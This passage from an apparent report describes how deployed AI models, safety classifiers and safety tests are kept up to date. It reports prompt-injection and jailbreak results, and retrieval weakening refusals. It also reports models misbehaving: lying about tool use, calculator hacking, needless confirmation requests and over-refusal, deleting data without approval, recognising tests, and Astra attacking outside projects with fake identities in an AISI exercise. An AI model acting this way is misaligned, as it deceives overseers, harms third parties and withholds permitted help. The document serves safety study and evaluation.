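*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent dated record. It describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety classifier to businesses, kept the classifier up to date after putting a new version into service on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, 15 new threats required an update, about one every four days. Some were new ways of disguising a request, and others were harmful subjects the classifier had never been trained on, such as helping people gamble.

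An automated system handled 14 of the 15 threats. Staff first confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts. Half are harmless but share the attack's style or subject, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything in that style or on that subject. The system keeps the prompts that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones, and trains a new version on these and the data from earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

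An outdated classifier can also block too much. The March version caught only 43% of harmful gambling prompts and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. It caught 97% of harmful prompts that used role-play, but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After the relevant updates, it caught about 98% or more of the harmful prompts in both groups and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones. Its scores on six general safety tests did not fall noticeably.

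This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how quickly the classifier became outdated. The researchers built their tests around threats that had already got past the classifier, so the March version was likely to score low. They also don't report what share of all harmful traffic these threats made up.

Automatic detection of unfamiliar prompts can miss threats. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six of the threats in Sangfor's record, it never flagged two kinds of misinformation as unfamiliar, because the prompts looked like ordinary text, and so it never updated on them. Sangfor's own system groups prompts that are far in meaning from the training data and sends groups of 30 or more to staff. But the company mainly learns about gaps in its coverage from customers, for example when a bank reports gambling requests that the classifier let through.

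## How can a released model be brought up to date?

Sangfor could retrain its safety classifier within a day. The main model is far larger and handles many more tasks, so developers change its weights much less often. They can update it by adding to the model's input without changing its weights, by altering the weights, or by replacing them entirely. These methods differ in whether they can correct facts, learned behaviour such as refusing, or the model's beliefs about its situation.

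### Stating the date and recent facts

An operator can add today's date and some recent facts to the system prompt, as Anthropic did with its notice about the suspended models. The added text takes effect in the next conversation. It can correct the date the model states and any fact the text includes, but it can't fit everything that changed in a year. For the rest, the operator has to hope that the date leads the model to use newer facts already in its weights.

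Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one chief executive succeeding another. They compared the probabilities that four small open-weight models gave to the old and new names. When the question had no date, every model gave the old name the higher probability in slightly more than half of the cases. The researchers then selected the cases where a model switched to the new name when the question began "As of" a later date. The model had evidently learned both names but favoured the wrong one when given no date. The table shows how often two other prompts made the model favour the new name in these cases.

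| Model | Cases found | Date placed before the question | Instruction to give the most up-to-date fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 80.5% | 19.3% |

Giving the model a date worked much better than telling it to be current, perhaps because the instruction doesn't specify which year is current. But the percentages in the date column are high partly because the researchers selected cases where a date had already changed the model's preference. For Llama-3.1-8B, they selected 596 cases, about one in eight of those where it preferred the old name. In many of the others, the model may never have learned the new name.

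The test also compared only two supplied names. When the models wrote their own answers, no prompt consistently produced the new name. These were base models, which are not trained for conversation, so a chat model might do better.

The software study by Wang, Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Telling coding models to avoid vulnerable library versions barely helped, while listing safer versions helped a lot. An operator who knows that a particular fact has changed should therefore state the new fact rather than rely on a general reminder.

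### Fetching current documents

Retrieval can supply far more facts, because the software adds only the passages that seem relevant to each question. Someone can correct a fact by replacing the document that contains it.

A retrieval system's answers are only as current as its documents. Zhang and Choi tested a system that used documents from 2018. It got 37.9% of questions right when marked against the correct answers for 2018, but only 17.1% when marked against those for 2021. The accuracy of T5, which had no documents, fell almost as much. A hospital that installs retrieval but doesn't keep the documents up to date will still get outdated answers.

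The system also has to decide when to search. Zhang and Choi trained a small model to predict how long a given fact will stay true. If the main model's training data are older than that, the system treats the model's answer as possibly outdated and can search for a current one. For example, if guidelines on a topic usually last four years and the training data are five years old, the system should search. The predictions were within three years of the true duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a method that always guessed the average. Using the predictions to lower the main model's confidence cut the average gap between its confidence and accuracy by 50% to 60%.

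An error of three years is still large for medical or security advice. A typical duration also cannot predict sudden changes, such as the recall of a drug that doctors have prescribed for decades. Searching every time is safer for high-stakes questions.

### Why a model may reject a correct document

A model's answer depends on both the text in its input and the associations in its weights. If thousands of training texts say that drug A is the first choice and a new guideline says it no longer is, the model may repeat the old advice even with the guideline in its input.

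Studies disagree widely about whether models follow the text they are given or their memorised answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the quality and amount of the evidence. When Longpre and colleagues only swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the new answer, models followed them 96% of the time. In a third study, models given 50 to 100 passages gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) adds that a model is more likely to rely on its memory when a document seems implausible.

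That is a problem for safety updates, because the most important ones are often surprising. A model with old weights can treat a reversal of long-standing advice as a mistake in the document. Gemini even treated real news reports as satire. These results suggest that an operator should supply the full text of a correction, with its date, source and reasons, and not just the corrected value.

Training a model to defer to every document would make it defer to false ones too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when its input included plausible text that contradicted what it had learned. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that, in its set-up, a model accepted false updates nearly as readily as true ones. Anyone who can add documents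 to the collection can then influence the model's answers.

The same study found that a model often repeated an outdated fact when the input contained both the old text and its correction. Operators who add a new document should therefore remove the one it replaces, or at least clearly mark it as outdated.

Models have no simple internal switch for choosing between memorised facts and documents. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some seem to make the model rely on the document, and others on the memorised fact. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which heads swapped these roles after a slight change in how strongly the two sources conflicted. Adjusting one head therefore may not reliably make a model follow the intended source.

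### Does retrieval weaken refusals?

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when the retrieved documents are safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval, but 7.9% of the time with documents that a classifier had judged safe. Most of the retrieved documents met this standard, so 81.8% of the model's unsafe responses with retrieval occurred when the classifier had judged every retrieved document safe.

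In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate the possible causes. They gave five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. Each model received the questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. The table shows how often the models gave the correct, and so potentially harmful, answer.

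| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some increase in unsafe answers is unsurprising, because the documents supply information that a small model may lack. A low rate without documents may therefore partly reflect a lack of knowledge. But a model with robust safety training should still refuse when the documents contain the answer. With unrelated documents, the models often declined because they couldn't find the answer, so these responses are weak evidence of whether they would have given it if they had found it.

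Three safety classifiers also judged the responses, because correct answers are not always harmful. Fewer responses were judged unsafe than correct, but the unsafe share was also highest for every model when the documents included the answer. With documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, the unsafe share stayed near or below its original level for three models, rose slightly for Phi-4 and rose clearly for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent without documents. With documents on the topic, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer, then gave instructions anyway.

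This may explain part of the earlier result for Llama-3-8B. A neutral encyclopaedia article can contain the answer to a harmful question and still count as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each test only once and avoided commercial models, whose terms of service prohibited the questions, so the rates may not hold for larger systems.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that can search. Models refused less often as they gained more access to retrieval, and sometimes less often than versions altered to remove their refusals. Safety instructions in the prompt restored only some of the refusals. Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline harmless questions because the retrieved text contains something harmful. An operator who adds retrieval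 therefore needs to repeat the refusal tests with retrieved documents in the input, using both harmful and harmless questions.

### Giving the model a written policy

Safety rules go out of date too, and an operator can supply current ones in writing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight classifier built for this. It takes the written policy and the content to be judged as input, reasons about how the rules apply, and gives a verdict, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and isn't given the policy behind the labels.

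OpenAI uses an internal tool similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. But OpenAI doesn't recommend gpt-oss-safeguard as the main chatbot. OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the safety policies during training, so the version they learned stays fixed with the weights.

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) proposes that the main model reason over written rules at each request. Developers could then change the rules without much retraining, but including a long document every time takes a lot of computation.

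The main uncertainty is how well models apply written rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, where an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, the model it was built from scored 32.5%, and the internal tool scored 52.2%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reasoning from a written policy also takes more computing. It used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, so OpenAI often has smaller classifiers select what needs a full review.

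*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can follow rules written after its training. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, averaging about 20 rules each. Models had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. In the easiest version, each rule stands alone. The next adds exceptions and conditions. The hardest rewrites the policy using invented concepts, so a model can't rely on familiar safety rules. GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, got the full set right in 54.0% of cases in the easiest version, 35.3% in the next and 12.9% in the hardest.

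These scores look worse than they are, because one mistake among 20 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right in 54% of cases:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

By the same calculation, 12.9% corresponds to about 90% per rule. An operator who only needs to know whether a conversation broke any rule might get better results. Most real updates change a few rules in familiar language, which should be easier to learn than a fictional system. Still, the drop from 54.0% to 12.9% suggests that models rely partly on what they already know about safety rules.

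Newer classifiers are trained specifically to apply the policy they are given. The training examples for *AdaGuard* (2026) include the same interaction under altered policies, for instance with a different permission, threshold or exception. The correct verdict can change with the policy, so the classifier can't rely on the interaction alone. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a classifier to select the relevant policy from a library before judging. This makes a large rulebook easier to use, but the classifier may select the wrong policy.

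### Editing stored facts

Researchers can also try to change a single fact inside the model. They find weights that strongly influence an answer and alter them so that the model gives a different answer. In principle, this corrects a known error without retraining the model or adding anything to its input.

The main weakness of editing facts in a model is that the edits often don't change its answers to questions that depend on those facts, as *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* notes from earlier research. For example, an edited model might give a drug's new maximum dose when asked directly but still plan a course of treatment around the old one. Safety information often matters most in this kind of indirect use.

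Hossain and colleagues tried a temporary edit that left the weights unchanged. They measured how adding a date to a question changed the model's internal numbers, averaged the difference, and added that average to them while the model processed undated questions. On new cases where the model was known to favour an outdated name, the edit made it favour the newer name 32% to 54% of the time. It also changed 15% to 21.5% of answers in a comparison group without this problem.

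Editing a model also requires knowing which facts are wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a detector to find the outdated preferences automatically, but it did little better than chance. When they used it to decide where to apply the edit, only 3% to 8% of the outdated preferences were corrected. They present the edit as a way to study models, not as a practical fix, and warn that the same technique could install a false belief without leaving a trace.

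Editing therefore works best for a few known errors that are important enough to justify checking each change. It is a poor way to update a model's knowledge of a whole field or to change how the model behaves.

### Further training and the loss of safety behaviour

A developer can update a released model by training its weights further on new text or example responses. This can change the model's factual knowledge, behaviour and beliefs about its situation all at once. Such training made Llama 2 give newer facts more often, and it sharply reduced misconduct in Anthropic's agent tests.

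Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, which depends on the same weights. Suppose a company trains a model on its tax documents. Every step adjusts the weights to make the model better at tax questions. The documents contain no harmful requests, so the training doesn't penalise the model for becoming worse at refusing them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found a few training passes over entirely harmless data can erase a model's refusals.

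Peng and colleagues show how this can happen in a single layer of the model. The layer multiplies its input h by its weights W and applies a simple function f, so its output is y = f(Wh). Write W₀ and h₀ for the values before further training, when the model refuses a particular harmful request. Training changes the weights by ΔW. It can also change the input by Δh, because earlier layers have changed as well. For small changes, the output moves by roughly

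Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The term W₀Δh is the effect of a changed input on the old weights, and ΔWh₀ is the effect of changed weights on the old input. Either can push the output away from the values that led to a refusal. A defence that limits only one of them leaves the other free to do damage.

Their method restricts changes in a layer's weights to directions that barely affect that layer's output on a set of harmful prompts. It also adds a penalty when internal features linked to refusal move away from their earlier values. In tests on four open-weight models, it led to less harmful behaviour than the other methods tested, with little loss of accuracy on the new task. But the protection is based on harmful prompts that researchers already have, so it may not cover later attacks.

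The original safety training may also affect how well refusals survive later training. An anonymous submission, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, reports that safety behaviour weakened more when the safety examples resembled the later training data. Its main experiments used Llama 2, so the effect may differ in current models.

An updated model needs new tests because the old results describe weights that are no longer in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) extends this argument to a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it or decides to change it. A safety report from before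 its release would then describe a different model.

The essay also argues that an operator can delete a harmful document used for retrieval, but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has put in the weights. A developer who has kept the previous weights can restore them, though this also undoes the improvements. The essay supports its claims with argument rather than measurements, and it describes continual learning as still far off for the most advanced models.

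### Replacing the model

A new model can have newer facts, different safety training and a more recent estimate of the current date. Its developer has often prepared it for newer uses as well. But it may not resist attacks better than the model it replaces.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four older multimodal models with their four successors. Each model received the same 726 harmful prompts, written by 26 specialists in attacking AI systems. Half of the prompts were text only, and half included an image. People rated the harm in each response.

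| Older model | Newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 | +42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 | +111% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 | −11% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 | −13% |

The changes that the paper reports as "+8%", "+10%", "−7%" and "−5%" are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the success rate against Claude more than doubled. The rise in the success rate against GPT came entirely from prompts with images, where the rate increased from 9% to 27%. For text-only prompts, it fell from 30% to 26%.

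The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. They match the paper's appendix, but its main text gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, which would make their increases larger. Seventeen people rated the older models, and a different 12 rated the newer ones. If the second group had only been stricter, all four families should have looked worse, but two improved. Greater strictness could still have exaggerated the increases and hidden part of the decreases.

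Ford and colleagues also found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often. That may make them more useful, but it gives an attacker more answers to work with. The researchers used the models through the developers' services, so they couldn't tell whether a change came from the weights or from filters around them. Pixtral Large is also bigger than Pixtral 12B, so age is not the only difference between them. All eight models are now at least a year old, and a company can't use these results to predict how a current upgrade will turn out, so it should run its own safety tests before it switches.

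### Who can apply an update

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer controls the weights. It can offer a new version to every customer at once and eventually shut down the old one. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in December, so customers still using it through OpenAI's own service will have to switch to another model. Until then, customers who have chosen a fixed snapshot can keep using it, which protects a working product from unexpected changes in behaviour but also keeps the old knowledge in use.

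Customers who use a hosted model can usually write their own system prompts and connect their own documents without asking the developer. They generally can't edit individual facts in the weights, and they can train the model further only if the developer offers that service. A company may therefore supply the model with current documents in its own field and still depend on the developer for better refusals.

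Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can update it by any method, including changing the weights. But if the original developer publishes a safer version, each owner has to notice it, download it and test it. Products built on the old weights need the same work, and their users may not know which model they are using. An owner can also decide to keep the old version or remove its refusals.

Old open-weight models remain in use, at least in research. Peng and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on four models, including Llama-2-7B-chat from 2023 and Llama 3-8B from 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both from 2024, for a study published in September 2026. Researchers may choose such models because they run on modest hardware or allow comparison with earlier work, so these studies don't show how many businesses rely on them. Download counts would also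 be a poor measure of business use, because one download can supply a service for years, while an automated system may download the same model many times without deploying it.

An isolated installation, such as one in a factory or a secure government network, has no internet connection. Staff have to bring in new documents, policies and weights by hand, and retrieval can find only what they have brought in. The computer's clock can still supply the date, which may draw attention to the model's age but adds no newer information. Isolation does limit what outside attackers can reach and what a mistaken action can affect, but the operator still needs a person responsible for updates and a schedule for bringing them in.

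| Method | What it updates | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and facts in the system prompt | Stated date and listed facts | Next conversation | The model ignores the text or lacks the newer fact |
| Retrieval | Facts covered by the documents | As soon as someone adds a document | Rejected corrections, false documents, weaker refusals |
| Written policy | Rules for judging content or responses | As soon as someone edits the policy | The model misapplies unfamiliar rules |
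| Editing stored facts | A few chosen facts | Quick for one fact, slow for many | Related answers stay outdated or unrelated ones change |
| Further training | Facts, behaviour and situational beliefs | Slow, because it needs data and new tests | Loss of earlier safety behaviour |
| Replacement | Potentially everything in the weights | Depends on the next release and on migration | New weaknesses, and old copies that stay in use |

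## How can safety tests be kept current?

Developers have to retest a model after an update, but the tests can be out of date. A typical safety test is a fixed list of prompts with a rule for grading the responses. Once developers know which prompts a model fails, they train the next model to handle them. The prompts also spread online, so they may end up in a later model's training data. Meanwhile, people invent attacks and uses that the list doesn't cover. A new model can therefore score better without being safer in use.

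### Better scores without safer use

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that scores on Connectors, a test made up of known injections, rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test could no longer show improvement, and OpenAI retired it before releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

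Newer prompt injections still sometimes worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, allowed 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated a success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on Connectors clearly didn't mean that it could resist prompt injection in general, although repeated attempts make Gray Swan's test harder than Connectors.

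A model's score on a safety test can improve while the unsafe behaviour becomes more common in real use. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses to 3.9% of the prompts about sexual content, down from 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Anyone relying on this test would have expected disallowed sexual content to become less common in real ChatGPT conversations, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Users may have asked for different things after the switch to GPT-5.2, so the change of model may not explain the whole rise.

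Attacks aimed at older models can exaggerate progress. OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreaks by instructing attacker models to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Sol was bound to do badly on prompts designed to exploit its generation's weaknesses. Astra's improvement is probably real, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used for training, and Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several messages. But the 91.5-point gap is a poor measure of how much safer Astra is in use.

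Training on the test has a similar effect, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. Leaked test items could do the same by accident. To rule this out, OpenAI wrote some of its tests after Astra's training had ended, including one that checks whether the model respects a blocked command. Each test works this way only once, because developers may use the results, or the test itself, to train the next model.

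### Outdated graders and answer keys

Most large safety tests use a language model to grade responses against written categories of harm. If a new kind of harm fits none of the categories, an unchanged grader will probably pass responses that contain it.

The nearest documented case is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI had no category for this at the time, although it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 releases that the company later studied. A grader designed to detect lies about tool use might have caught some cases. A list of categories can therefore miss a common failure, but this case doesn't show how often an unchanged grader would have failed to flag it.

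Graders can also mark harmless responses as harmful. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on hateful content, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, GPT-5.5's score is 1.000. The correction to the grading may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had also combined the hate and harassment categories and may have tested a later version of the model.

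In medicine, a test's answer key can become outdated. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In October 2026, its developers found that their answer on acute rheumatic fever did not match the current guideline, so a model that gave the current advice could have lost a mark. They corrected the key and regraded the models' stored answers, which was much cheaper than running all 28 models again.

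Updating a grader can change the results even when the responses stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a grader's instructions on the same responses from six models. On copyright requests, the share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks overall, but some in the middle swapped. A developer who changes a grader therefore needs to regrade old responses with the new version, or a difference caused by the grader may look like a change in the model.

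### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that replaces the fixed list of prompts with recent conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it deployment simulation. It aims to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, and it works as follows:

1. The developer takes a random sample of conversations with an earlier model and removes identifying details.
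2. It keeps each conversation up to one of the user's messages and deletes everything after that, including the earlier model's reply.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so the developer can compare the forecast with what happened.

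If the graders flag K of N replies, the forecast is

forecast rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

The added half prevents a forecast of exactly zero. With no flagged replies among 200,000, for example, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' products, so the forecasts don't cover these.

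The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to fabricated facts. They compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will occur at the same rate as in the previous model. The other converts results on OpenAI's difficult prompts into a forecast, which was possible for only nine of the 20 kinds.

### How accurate the forecasts were

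The researchers measured errors as a ratio:

error factor = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A factor of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual rate. The median factor across all releases was 1.5. The table shows five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor, simulation | Error factor, assuming no change |
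|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

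Whether a rate rises or falls may matter more to a release decision than the exact size of the change. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. The difficult prompts did so for 7, about what chance would give. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates and the difficult prompts for 16.

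Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not predict the rates better than the assumption that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. The simulation's large error on fabricated facts also cancelled out its gain on lying about tools. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

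Williams and colleagues also revised the test after GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, so it was not a pure forecast. They had registered predictions before the release, but they improved the simulation and replaced those predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two errors, both of which had made the simulation look better. After the corrections, the simulation still beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation.

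To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

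Those improvements made the next forecasts harder to check. OpenAI says in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* that it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the actual rates. The company did find some support for the simulation's forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real coding work, it saw an increase of similar size.

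Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of cases from each group of traditional tests. The advantage may be smaller for newer models acting as agents. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work by a mix of models. Astra had 34 replies flagged as seriously misaligned and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test, so test awareness expressed in their reasoning doesn't explain it.

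Replaying conversations rarely catches very uncommon failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, as tested, to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that a sample of one million contains even a single case is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or just under 10%. Developers still need targeted tests for rare and catastrophic harms.

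### Uses that don't exist yet

Past conversations can't show how a model will behave in a use that doesn't exist yet. If a chatbot can't make payments, it never had the chance to send money to a fraudster in its old conversations. Replaying those conversations with a new model can't reveal that failure, however many the developer includes. The new model also answers messages that people wrote to an older one, and people may ask more of a more capable model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

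An experiment with older conversations gives some idea of how quickly the data lose value. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, with models released in late 2025 and early 2026. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Different people contributed to WildChat, so age may not account for the whole gap. Old conversations still seem useful for forecasting ordinary chat, but they contain little about tasks people began giving models later.

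OpenAI has extended the method to agents, using about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulating model access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However accurate the simulation is, the test only covers tasks that staff had already given to an agent.

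Invented scenarios can test how models behave in uses that don't exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote one after models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated all the tools, so nothing real was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. In some of those runs, it created fake identities or made useful contributions to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

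OpenAI's replay of coding tasks found no sign that Astra was following a broader harmful plan. This is compatible with the AISI result because staff had not asked for anything like the AISI exercise. The replay estimates how often failures occur in known work, while the AISI exercise shows that a particular failure is possible. Nobody knows how often real users will create similar conditions, so the 60 runs can't be used to estimate how often the failure would occur in actual use.

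Invented scenarios are also limited to what their designers think of, and models may recognise them as tests. Astra often considered that the AISI environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

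A developer can test a model on invented scenarios before launching a new kind of tool, then also replay real conversations once people start using it. The gap between the tests and real use is largest in the first weeks after launch, when there are few conversations to replay.

### Adding, hiding and retiring test items

Developers of public tests can also add items for new attacks, retire those that every model passes, and keep some items private so that models can't memorise the answers from training data. A model may still realise that a private item is a test, though. GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% and 99.5% of the cases from two of OpenAI's private tests as tests, nearly the same as for public ones. Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes.

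Replacing a test can change how models rank. HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health advice, was more than a year old by July 2026. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' uses, because improvements on it better predict improvements on other tests. The table shows scores and ranks for five of the eight models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card*.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
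|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 (1st) | 46.2 (6th) |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 (8th) | 39.6 (8th) |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 (4th) | 45.9 (7th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 (5th) | 51.8 (4th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 (joint 2nd) | 60.5 (1st) |

GPT-5 still ranks first on the older test but sixth on the newer one, where it scores more than 14 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The change of subject may explain part of this difference, since advising a doctor is different from advising a patient. The top scores on the older test are also so close that small errors could change their order. Rankings also depend on the penalty these scores include for long answers. Without it, GPT-5.1 would rank first on HealthBench instead of last.

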